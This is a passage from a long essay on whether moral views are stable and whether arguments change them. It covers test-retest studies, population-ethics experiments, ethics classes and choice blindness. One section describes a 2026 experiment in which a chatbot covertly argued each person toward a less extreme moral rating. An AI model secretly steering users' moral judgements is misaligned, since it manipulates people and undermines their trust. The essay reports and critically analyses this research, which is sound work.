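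First-hand accounts of leaving negative utilitarianism are harder to find. Around 2019 Teo Ajantaival asked readers of the forum LessWrong why they reject it. One person who answered had once held the view and found it unbearable. If everything had value only as a way to reduce suffering, most of what they cared about was pointless. They could hardly enjoy anything without thinking it would be better for everyone if they learned not to need it. Part of them tried to suppress every desire that didn't help reduce suffering while another part resisted, so they got little done. They eventually decided they would reduce more suffering if they stopped endorsing the view.

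A convinced negative utilitarian could agree with that decision and still think the theory true, much as an insomniac can agree that it would help to stop trying to sleep. But the former believer also gave reasons for thinking it false. They had come to doubt that any simple, unified theory of value is right. They also imagined a version of themselves who no longer suffered but still wanted to see friends and make art, and so had motives unrelated to suffering. A negative utilitarian can reply that wanting something doesn't prove that it has value. The former believer still considers reducing suffering one of the most urgent tasks, but no longer thinks that a dead world would be as good as one full of happy beings.

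Another respondent had leaned towards negative utilitarianism because they believed the correct theory would be simple enough for any intelligent civilization to arrive at. They later decided there was no reason to expect civilizations to converge on the same values.

### When only the weights change

Some of these people may not have changed theories at all. Tomasik, for example, thinks that amounts of happiness and suffering don't exist in the world for us to measure, so every utilitarian has to choose numbers that express how much they care about each experience. He might give +1 to a minute of sunshine, +3 to a minute of wonderful music and −3 to stubbing his toe. His numbers for everyday pains are close to other people's, but he gives torture a far larger negative number than most people would. He therefore calls himself a classical utilitarian who has chosen different numbers. He used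 to give severe pain somewhat less weight relative to pleasure, and he says he changed his numbers without changing his theory.

The philosopher Pablo Stafforini disagreed. He thinks he can tell by introspection that one experience was twice as intense as another, without deciding how much either matters. If he can, giving unequal weight to a pain and a pleasure of equal intensity departs from the classical view and needs a justification. Toby Ord had earlier called Tomasik basically a classical utilitarian, but in this discussion he said he could not tell whether Tomasik held that view or the weak negative one. Nobody disputed what Tomasik's numbers were, but they disagreed about whether happiness and suffering have a common scale. The same question makes N-ratios hard to interpret.

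Stafforini also guessed that Tomasik first felt that no pleasure could outweigh the worst pains, then saw that this led to an untenable theory, and finally settled for a very large but finite weight. Stafforini thought Tomasik should have distrusted the original feeling, just as we distrust our intuitions about matter when physics refutes them. Tomasik saw no reason to adopt a view more counterintuitive than it had to be. Two people can therefore accept the same objection to the lexical view but disagree about whether to return to equal weights or keep as much of the old view as the objection allows.

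In practice, the weights people give to suffering and happiness can matter more than the name of their theory. Ord said he would accept a day of torture in return for ten happy years. Tomasik said he wouldn't accept even ten seconds. A day is 8,640 times as long as ten seconds, so if both men weighed torture in proportion to its length, Tomasik would require more than 8,640 times as much happiness as Ord for the same amount of torture. Someone who moved from Ord's weights to Tomasik's could come to oppose many futures they had welcomed, and would still be a classical utilitarian by Tomasik's definition.

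Tomasik's own weights varied from day to day. Another member recalled him saying that he would burn at the stake for two minutes only in exchange for at least a million extra years of the best life. Tomasik replied that the figure was a million or more on some days, at least a thousand on others, and perhaps as low as a hundred when he felt brave. His figure thus varied by a factor of ten thousand without any new argument, which is about as large as the minimum gap between him and Ord.

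Tomasik seems to have leaned in the opposite direction from Singer, from hedonistic toward preference utilitarianism. In 2013 he called himself a hedonistic utilitarian. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006, last updated 2017), he says he has strong intuitions on both sides but thinks he may side more with satisfying idealized preferences.

### Why the causes remain uncertain

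People who read an argument and keep their view usually don't describe the experience, unlike people who change their minds. One exception is Ajantaival, who, after reading the replies on LessWrong, planned to stop trying to rescue the reputation of negative utilitarianism but was still defending similar views in 2022.

The number of accounts in each direction is also a poor guide to which arguments are stronger. Suppose 1,000 classical utilitarians and 100 negative utilitarians read the best case against their own view, and 5 per cent of each group convert and write about it. There would be 50 essays about leaving the classical view and 5 about leaving the negative one, even though the two cases were equally persuasive.

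Converts also write with hindsight. When Vinding calls his old reasoning a deceptive trick, he is judging it by the view he holds now. A philosophy student who grew up looking down on utilitarianism later blamed this partly on uncritical admiration for certain philosophers, but worried that this explanation might be confabulated. Singer's dates are hard to fit together. In 2019 he told Wiblin and colleagues that he had abandoned Hare's theory perhaps 15 years earlier, under the influence of Parfit's *On What Matters*, which came out in 2011, though Parfit had circulated drafts for years. The interview in The Sun Magazine confirms that Singer once held the preference view, but not why he left it.

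Even with a perfect memory, Singer could not know what he would have believed if he had written the book with someone else. He already had doubts, so he might have reached the hedonistic view anyway, or he might have revised his old one. Shlegeris faces a further difficulty because his beliefs about consciousness, his trust in other people, his attitude to cooperation and his way of using theories all changed within a few years, and any one of these changes might have been enough to keep him from pressing the button.

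## How stable moral judgements are without new arguments

The compensation Tomasik would require for being burned at the stake varied from day to day without any new argument. To know how an argument affects people's views, we first need to know how much those views change without it.

### The same dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later gave people six dilemmas in which someone can cause one death so that five others live. Participants rated whether the person should do it, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning neither. They rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the cases harder to remember. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so order can't explain the changes in their ratings. Of the 461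 people who started, nearly all of them British, 288 came back and passed the attention checks in both rounds.

On average, 49 per cent of the ratings for a dilemma changed, typically by about two points. Fourteen per cent of ratings were reversals, in which the participant switched from one week to the next between thinking that the person should act and thinking that they should not. The average reversal was 3.6 points out of a possible six, so few were slips from 3 to 5. A further 11 per cent of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

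The reversals were spread across many participants. Fifty-four per cent reversed at least once, most of them on only one dilemma, and only 5 per cent gave each of the six dilemmas the same rating both times. The reversal rate also varied by dilemma. It was lowest, at 8 per cent, in the well-known case of killing a patient to transplant the organs into five others, and reached 20 per cent in another case.

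The correlation between the two rounds averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that participants kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. Helzer and colleagues also found 0.66 in 2017, but they correlated each person's average over five dilemmas, which should be steadier than a single rating. Answers to questionnaires about general moral statements aren't clearly more stable. One team reported correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 for the five scales of a popular questionnaire, and another reported 0.46 to 0.75 for the same scales. The comparison is loose because the intervals and rating scales differed, but it doesn't suggest that judgements about killing dilemmas are unusually unstable.

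### Whether people had thought again

These changes would be less troubling if participants had spent the week thinking and found reasons to change their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this by inviting everyone back for a third round after another 6 to 8 days. The remaining 241 participants reversed 12 per cent of their ratings between the second and third rounds.

Participants were more likely to change a rating if they had already changed it once, and the odds of a reversal were about five times as high after an earlier reversal. The researchers concluded that changes did not generally persist. They took this as evidence against the idea that reasons had caused the changes, because a change made for a reason should last.

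That conclusion is too strong for the reversals. Suppose people answer yes or no at random, each with a fixed tendency towards one answer. Someone who has given one yes and one no is equally likely to have given them in either order, so a third answer a week later would undo the reversal half of the time. A rough calculation from the published odds and percentages suggests that only about a third of reversals were followed by another, whereas more than half of all changed ratings changed again. Many reversals therefore probably lasted at least another week. Some people may have changed their minds, or they may have remembered their latest answer and repeated it.

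The other two tests give better grounds for doubting that reasons explain most of the changes. Participants completed measures of how open they were to evidence against their beliefs, how much they enjoyed hard thinking, and how well they resisted tempting wrong answers to short maths problems. None of the three predicted who would change a rating. People who enjoyed thinking reversed their judgements slightly more often, and people who did well on the maths problems slightly less often, but both effects were very weak, and the measure of enjoyment was unreliable in this sample.

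Participants also reported whether they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. Sixteen per cent said they had, and they accounted for 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two rounds, so they reversed only slightly more often than everyone else. Some of them had not changed any rating.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people often misjudge the causes of their own opinions. They suggest giving participants arguments between rounds as a more direct test. They also mention tiredness, mood, surroundings and measurement error as possible reasons why judgements changed between rounds. If participants were careless because nothing was at stake, their judgements about real cases could be much more stable.

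Careless answers and real fluctuation create the same problem for experiments that test arguments. If 200 people read an argument between two rounds and 40 of them reverse their judgement of a dilemma, about 28 would probably have done so anyway. Estimating that number requires a comparison group that reads nothing relevant, and even then the experimenter can't tell which 12 people reversed because of the argument.

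### Measuring the weight on suffering

These dilemmas concern killing, and someone could have stable views about killing but not about how much happiness makes up for suffering. Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* has a question that measures views on this trade-off by asking how large a utopia must be to make up for 100 people in extreme suffering.

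Althaus suggests that the answers may fluctuate because of mood or because people have reflected further. He also expects the wording to matter, such as whether the question is about creating the world or preserving it. He therefore suggests asking a few hundred people about thirty such questions and ranking their answers to each. If the people who demand the most happiness on one question also tend to demand the most on the others, it makes sense to speak of a person's general N-ratio, even if a change of wording doubles everyone's answers. He guesses that people who have already reflected a lot will have more stable ratios, but he had no data on this.

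Althaus later worked on nine experiments with Mogensen and the psychologists Lucius Caviola and Geoffrey Goodwin. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports a total of 5,776 participants, but its figures for the separate experiments add up to 4,776 people recruited and 4,191 included in the analyses. All were Americans recruited online.

Participants in the first three experiments judged what percentage of a population would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. In the first, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people as if they were being tortured. The second introduced a scale from −100 to +100 and varied whether the happiness and suffering were extreme or mild. In the third, both were mild, and participants were told that they were equally intense and that the people experiencing them would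 regard an hour of each, taken together, as exactly neutral.

| Happiness and suffering | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love and torture | 75% | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| Both extreme | 72% | 2.6 | 1.11 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 | 1.55 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 | 0.46 |
| Both mild | 65% | 1.8 | 1.00 |
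| Both mild and equally intense | 62% | 1.6 | 0.93 |

The effect size is the distance between the average answer and 50 per cent, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Participants wanted more happy people than unhappy ones in every version. They gave almost the same percentages when asked how much of a single life had to be happy.

Not all the ratios in the table are N-ratios, because an N-ratio also depends on how intense the experiences are. If mild happiness is +1 and extreme suffering is −100, a classical utilitarian would want about 99 per cent of people to be happy, but participants asked for only 82 per cent. If extreme happiness is +100 and mild suffering is −1, a classical utilitarian would be satisfied with 1 per cent, but participants asked for 62 per cent. Taken literally, the average answers imply an N-ratio of about 0.05 in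 the first case and 160 in the second. Participants probably wanted a comfortable majority of happy people and adjusted it a little for intensity, rather than multiplying the number of people by intensity.

The version with equal intensities avoids this problem, and its average answer does imply an N-ratio of about 1.6. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants said either 50 or 51, as a classical utilitarian would. The average is higher because others wanted much more happiness.

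Participants in the love and torture experiment also reported how happy they felt at that moment, and their happiness was unrelated to the percentage they gave. This is some evidence against Althaus's suggestion that mood affects people's answers. However, the experiment compared happier people with less happy ones and did not test whether the same person's answer changes with their mood.

### How much the question matters

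The extra weight on suffering disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), 157 participants rated adding an extremely happy person about 1.1 points above the midpoint and adding an extremely unhappy person about 0.9 points below it. The difference between these distances was small (d = 0.13) and could easily have been chance. A second experiment with 369 people gave the same result, whether the world was empty or already contained ten billion people in a neutral state.

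The asymmetry returned when participants judged the size of whole civilizations. They had only a slight preference for larger happy populations over smaller ones (d = 0.23), but a strong preference for smaller unhappy populations over larger ones (d = 0.91). But they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages, though some participants may have worried about these anyway.

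Questions about acting produced much higher ratios. In a pilot, 172 people considered pressing a button to create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer, and stated how many generally happy people it would also need before they would press it. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred to one. Caviola and colleagues also describe a smaller pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which 14 people considered causing one person a minute of intense pain to give others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of others would be enough. Someone may consistently believe that a world is good and still refuse to create it, so a person who answers 1.6 when judging a world and 100 when deciding whether to create it has not necessarily changed their mind.

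Most of these questions were put to different people, so the answers can't show whether individuals were inconsistent. One experiment tested this by asking the same people two questions about average and total welfare within a few minutes. Participants first compared a group of 1,000 people with a group of 2,000 that included 1,000 others who were less extremely happy or less extremely unhappy. Then they judged in general terms whether adding happy or unhappy people was good or bad. Among those asked about unhappy people, 35 per cent said that adding more of them was bad, but had preferred the larger group because its average was higher. Among those asked about happy people, 27 per cent said that adding more of them was good, but had preferred the smaller group because its average was higher.

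### What prompting reflection changed

Two of the nine experiments tested whether reflection affects such judgements. The researchers told some participants to answer quickly and follow their first reaction, and others to think "long and hard" and not to follow their gut blindly. Both experiments concerned average and total welfare, and neither tested whether reflection changes the weight people put on suffering.

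In the first study, with 461 participants, reflection moved people towards the population with more total happiness. For instance, participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with 100,000 people at level 70, on a scale where 4 meant equally good and higher numbers favoured the larger population. Those who answered intuitively averaged 3.5, leaning towards the smaller population, while those who reflected averaged 4.2, leaning towards the larger one.

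But the effect was small. The instruction to reflect explained about 2 per cent of the variation in answers in both experiments. In the second, which had 482 participants, the difference was clear for happy populations (d = 0.30) but could have been due to chance for unhappy ones (d = 0.21). Caviola and colleagues think reflection helps people notice what follows from looking only at averages, but they also suggest that people might intuitively focus on total welfare when it is easier to work out. Thinking about one choice for a few more minutes is also very different from studying philosophy for years.

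### Philosophers over eleven years

Professional philosophers have reflected far more than most people. The PhilPapers surveys asked them the same 30 questions in 2009 and 2020, including which broad ethical theory they favoured. PhilPeople, an online database of philosophers, compares the two surveys by "swing", which is an answer's gain in support minus the average gain across answers to the same question. If support for one of two answers rises from 50 to 54 per cent while the other falls from 40 to 36, the swing to the first is four points.

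Among philosophers who took part both times, most swings were below two points. The largest was 5.9 points, towards not diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Consequentialism, the family of theories (including utilitarianism) that judge acts by their outcomes, lost 4.0 points, and virtue ethics gained 4.4. These are small changes over eleven years in which the participants presumably encountered many arguments.

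Many participants may have changed their minds even though the swings were small, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 100 out of 1,000 philosophers gave up consequentialism for virtue ethics and another 100 did the opposite, a fifth of them would have changed their view and the swing would be zero. A swing of 5.9 points means that at least 5.9 per cent of participants changed their answer, but the true share could be much higher. The survey also counted classical and negative utilitarians together as consequentialists, so a move from one to the other would not show up.

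Department averages are even less informative about individuals, because departments hire new people. PhilPeople therefore separates comparisons of departments from comparisons of the same people. Those who answered both surveys moved slightly towards no on whether we can know anything independently of experience, while the average answer among everyone else in their departments moved towards yes.

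### Stable groups and changing individuals

A group's average can stay the same while many of its members reverse their views. Suppose 40 out of 100 people approve of an act. If seven of them turn against it within a week and seven others come to approve, approval is still 40 per cent, although 14 people have changed their minds. Caviola and colleagues could probably repeat their experiments and get similar averages, but this would not show that any participant would give the same answer again. A correlation between people's old and new answers can instead miss a shift that everyone shares. If everyone's N-ratio doubled, the correlation between the old and new ratios would be 1, but many people would now reject futures they had accepted.

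For someone trying to record Ines's value profile, individual fluctuation is the more serious problem, and asking her several times would reduce it. If one answer has a correlation of r with another given a week later, and the fluctuations are independent, the average of k answers has a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

with a fresh average of k answers. With r = 0.66, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, averaging four answers would raise the correlation to about 0.89.

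Averaging works less well if Ines is moving between two views and has reasons for each. In the earlier example, her N-ratio swung between 7 and 4 as she reread two arguments, so her average would be 5.5. After one argument, she would reject a future with five units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and after the other she would accept it. Using the average would mean rejecting it based on a ratio she never settles on.

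## Experiments on whether arguments change moral views

People's moral judgements often change within a week even without a new argument, so the most useful experiments compare people who were given an argument with similar people who were not.

### Ethics classes

In the largest classroom experiment, described in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat can't justify the suffering that producing it causes. They discussed the article for fifty minutes and could watch an eleven-minute advocacy video with footage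 from factory farms.

About a week later, 43 per cent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of students in the charity groups (d = 0.35). If the groups were otherwise alike, the class changed the answers of at least one student in seven.

The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts for 495 students who paid for food with their campus cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups. The effect showed no sign of fading, and the researchers estimate that it lasted at least several weeks. Cokelet and Singer had predicted a fall, while Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change because philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other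 professors but report eating it about as often. The researchers found no effect on what students bought with a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. But only a third of the students used the voucher, and in both groups just 10 per cent of those who did bought something vegetarian with it.

It is less clear that Rachels's argument was responsible. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose meat were vegetarians, some of whom told their students. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent among one assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's. Even among students who skipped the videos, 38 per cent of the meat groups agreed, compared with 27 per cent of the charity groups, so the video can't be the whole explanation. Students' opinions were also only weakly related to what they bought (r = −0.13), so those who bought less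 meat may not have been the ones who found the argument convincing.

The charity groups read an article by Singer against spending money on luxuries, but they were slightly less inclined to avoid luxuries than students who had never read it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the article may have annoyed its readers or made them realize how much they would have to give up.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports a follow-up by the same researchers. All 730 students read and discussed Rachels's article, and half also saw an advocacy video. The students again ate less meat.

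In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students through a semester of moral philosophy at Princeton and compared them with 62 students not taking the course. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated fourteen practices, such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty, on a seven-point scale from wrong to right. On the twelve practices that the course had time to cover, the philosophy students' ratings moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' ratings did, and were more likely to cross the midpoint of the scale.

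The students did not simply adopt their lecturer's opinions. He kept his views private and disagreed with some of the shifts. Views changed most on eating meat and buying luxuries, and on these topics the students agreed with each other less at the end than at the beginning. Views on abortion barely changed.

Oktar and colleagues also asked students how much they relied on intuition and on deliberation for each judgement. Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, whereas those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but did not change their views more. The researchers conclude that philosophy changes views mainly by making people doubt their intuitions. The evidence for this is weak, because a one-point drop in reliance on intuition was associated with only 0.04 points more change. Half of the class also spent part of their weekly discussions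 on how intuition can bias judgement, and this made little difference. Students had also chosen the course themselves, although the two groups looked similar on the traits measured.

### Whether better arguments persuade more

A class can change students' views even if good arguments persuade no better than bad ones. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether good arguments do persuade better, using a story about adult siblings who have consensual sex. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among participants who had extra time to reflect. We would expect this pattern if reflection helps people tell good arguments from bad.

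Two larger attempts to repeat the experiment did not reproduce its result. Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave Czech students either no time or two minutes to think about the argument. Among the first 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made any difference. Among a further 717, the strong argument was more persuasive, but the effect was very small and no larger for those who had time to think. Paxton and colleagues had also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after working through a short test of reflective thinking. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two more failed replications of their 2012 paper, including at least one of this result.

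Two minutes is a short time, and people condemn incest unusually firmly, but reasons also had little effect in ordinary dilemmas. In an experiment reported in *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose one of two options and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their decision whichever reasons they read, and their first decision predicted their final one much better than the reasons did. They also rated reasons for their own choice more favourably than reasons against it.

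Some of this resistance may be sensible. A person who has already thought of the opposing reasons learns nothing from reading them. Stanley's participants had also just committed themselves to an answer, whereas the Riverside researchers asked for students' opinions only after the class. That may partly explain why the class had a clearer effect.

### A single counterexample

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked 195 people online to judge a series of cases, without giving them any argument. For some, the last case was about killing a patient to transplant the organs into five others, and for the rest it was unrelated to morality. Everyone then rated the principle that in emergencies one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". They answered by moving a marker along a line without numbers, which made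 it hard to remember and repeat an answer later.

People who had just judged the transplant case agreed less with the principle than the others did (d = 0.79). The difference remained about six hours later among the 67 people who returned (d = 0.59).

Participants might have lowered their rating just to look consistent with the verdict they had just given. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore asked some people about the principle only after the six hours had passed. These people also agreed with it less if they had seen the transplant case. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the comparison group would give the principle a higher rating 67 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Among people who had also rated the principle straight after the cases, the figure was about 80 per cent.

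This resembles the conflict between P, Q and R. Participants could not comfortably accept both the principle and their verdict on the transplant case, and many seem to have become less committed to the principle. This fits Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's finding that the transplant case had the lowest reversal rate of their six dilemmas.

Another explanation is that participants came to understand the principle differently. Someone who reads "whatever means necessary" without context may think of breaking down a door, but after the transplant case the same words bring to mind cutting up a patient. Horne and colleagues accept that some participants may have read the principle in the weaker way, in which case their moral views need not have changed. About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment also did not return, although their initial ratings did not differ reliably from those of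 the participants who did.

### A chatbot that pushed ratings up or down

In the experiments described so far, everyone in a group saw the same material, but a chatbot can adapt what it says to each person's stated view. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative, and rated how immoral each behaviour was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same behaviour again.

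In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and covertly tried to shift the person's rating. If the rating was above 5, it argued for leniency by raising points such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under or whether the damage could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness by raising points such as foreseeable harm or the duties of the wrongdoer's role. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. In the four control rounds, a chatbot talked about harmless topics such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. The rounds came in random order. Forty-seven people rated all eight behaviours again 14 to 16 days later.

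| What the chatbot did | Before | Five minutes later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people appear in the first row because the others had no low ratings for the chatbot to raise. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot had less influence on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Overall, this effect was modest at first and had disappeared two weeks later.

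Participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but someone can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still find it pleasant and persuasive.

### Regression to the mean

The chatbot's rule could make ordinary fluctuations in people's ratings look like persuasion. An unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low rating by a higher one, even if nobody says anything to the person in between. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose Ines's rating of the manager varies between 4 and 8 and averages 6. If she happens to say 8, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if she happens to say 4, it argues for strictness. In either case, the best guess for her rating two weeks later is 6, so the chatbot will appear to have succeeded in both directions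 even though it had no effect.

By a rough calculation, regression to the mean alone could produce about two-thirds of the change in ratings in each direction. The average first rating in the experiment was about 6. Suppose ratings two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.66, as ratings a week apart did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. We would then expect a first rating of 7.5 to be followed by one of about 7.0 (6 + 0.66 × 1.5), and a first rating of 3.2 by one of about 4.2. The actual averages after two weeks were 6.8 and 4.7. The correlation comes from dilemmas about killing, so it may be wrong for these milder cases.

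The control condition in the table doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because it averages high and low ratings together. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the average would hardly change. The overall measure of persuasion that Teng and colleagues used has the same problem. For the cases the chatbot discussed, they counted a move in the direction it was pushing as positive, so regression would raise the score. For the control cases, they counted upward moves as positive and downward moves as negative, so regression would mostly cancel out.

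Teng and colleagues recognized the problem and, in a supplement, divided the control cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed reliably over the five minutes, while the cases the chatbot discussed moved in the direction it argued for. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, though the effect for leniency was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

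The later ratings are harder to interpret. Over the next two weeks, ratings of control cases that had started high fell significantly, while ratings of cases where the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to show that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings were falling towards the level the persuaded ratings had already reached, the difference between them was shrinking. To see how much of the effect was left, we would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, and the supplement only gives separate results for the two periods. Ratings of control cases that had started low rose somewhat, but too few people had such cases for a clear result.

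Even the immediate effect has another possible cause. The chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Participants spent five minutes thinking about the manager in one condition and about cats and dogs in the other. Perhaps anyone who thinks about a case for five minutes notices complications and gives a less extreme rating. The researchers could have ruled this out by choosing the direction at random for every rating, as they did for ratings of exactly 5.

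### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, randomly assigned the direction of the arguments. They instructed one chatbot to reason from utilitarian principles and another from deontological ones, which treat some acts as wrong even when they would produce the best results. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. The discussions averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

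The researchers compared each person's answers to different kinds of dilemma and gave them separate scores for deontological and utilitarian inclinations, so a person could score high or low on both. The deontological score is higher for people who refuse to cause harm even when it would produce the best result, and the utilitarian score is higher for people who accept harm only when it would produce the best result.

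The two groups started with similar scores. After the discussions, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontology than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on utilitarianism (d = 0.98). Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 but were still clear.

Regression to the mean can't easily explain this, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much either group would have changed anyway, but this doesn't affect the difference between them. A more serious limitation is that participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Some may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases without changing how they would judge new ones. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the chatbots also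 affected people's opinions of social and political policies, which suggests that the influence went beyond the dilemmas.

### What influence in both directions shows

If the same method can move people towards either side of a question, a shift towards one side is not evidence that that side has better reasons. The people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot would probably have become more deontological if they had been randomly assigned to the deontological one. The chatbot's instructions influenced the direction of the change more than the merits of the two positions did.

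Participants may still have been reasonable to change their views. A juror should think guilt more likely after hearing only the prosecution, and less likely after hearing only the defence. Both of Teng's lists of considerations, the pressure on the wrongdoer and the foreseeable harm, are relevant to how bad the behaviour was. The problem is that participants heard only considerations that the chatbot had selected to change their answer.

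Neither chatbot experiment varied the quality of the reasons, so neither can show whether people respond to it. Paxton's design does vary it, and in the larger replications a strong argument did at best slightly better than a weak one. So people's views are open to influence, but that influence need not depend on how good the reasons are. It might depend on this more in other settings, such as a course where students hear both sides and have months to think.

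### Defending an answer one never gave

People can also defend a new position without hearing any argument for it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. The questionnaire was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When participants turned the first page over, a slip stuck to the glue and came off, uncovering reversed versions of the statements above the same ratings. A person who had agreed that governments should not monitor email traffic on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked each person to read some of the answers aloud and explain them.

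Two of the answers each person discussed had been reversed in this way. Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged participants' defences of their supposed views, and found that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answers. Participants noticed reversals more often when they had given a strong answer, but they still missed nearly a third when their answer had been at either end of the scale.

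Psychologists call this choice blindness. The experimenters gave no reasons for either side, so participants had to supply their own. Stanley's participants favoured reasons that supported the decision they had made, while Hall's found reasons for a decision they only thought they had made. This suggests people may partly be defending whatever they believe their answer was. Participants in Teng's experiment may have done the same, since the chatbot kept asking them to explain their ratings, which gave them a chance to persuade themselves.

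Choice blindness makes it harder to trust people's explanations of why they changed their minds, including published accounts of conversion. If people can give sincere and coherent reasons for a view they did not hold a few minutes earlier, the reasons a convert gives may not be the ones that caused the conversion. Someone who has spent years on a question is presumably harder to fool than a passer-by answering a survey. In Hall's experiment, politically active participants were more likely to spot a reversal when the statement concerned a current political issue than when it was an abstract principle.

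People can also defend a view for a minute without adopting it. Hall and colleagues explained the trick to participants straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the new opinions would have lasted. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used a similar method with political statements in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote, although earlier work in Sweden had found a change. Participants in Argentina were also less confident about the altered answers than about the others, even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that some trace of the original opinion remained.

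### How far this is from a change of theory

Most participants in these experiments judged particular acts. None had to say whether they accepted classical or negative utilitarianism, or how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering. Classical utilitarians, negative utilitarians and people who believe in animal rights can all agree with Rachels about factory farming, so a student could accept that conclusion without changing their moral theory.

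The changes were also partial. Of the 133 Riverside students with at least five larger purchases after the class, only two were clearly vegetarian, and one of those two had bought no meat before the class either. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the utilitarian chatbot raised people's utilitarian scores without lowering their deontological ones, so they cared more about consequences but were no less reluctant to cause harm. We would expect someone converting to utilitarianism to change in both respects. Horne and colleagues came closest to testing a theory, because they asked about a general principle, but the principle was a single sentence and they followed people for only six hours.

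Averages also don't show how many people reversed their view, which is the change that matters most here. The chatbot's arguments for leniency lowered ratings by half a point on average. Every rating could have fallen by half a point, in which case almost nobody would have reversed their view. Or one in eight could have fallen by four points while the rest stayed the same, in which case some people would have.

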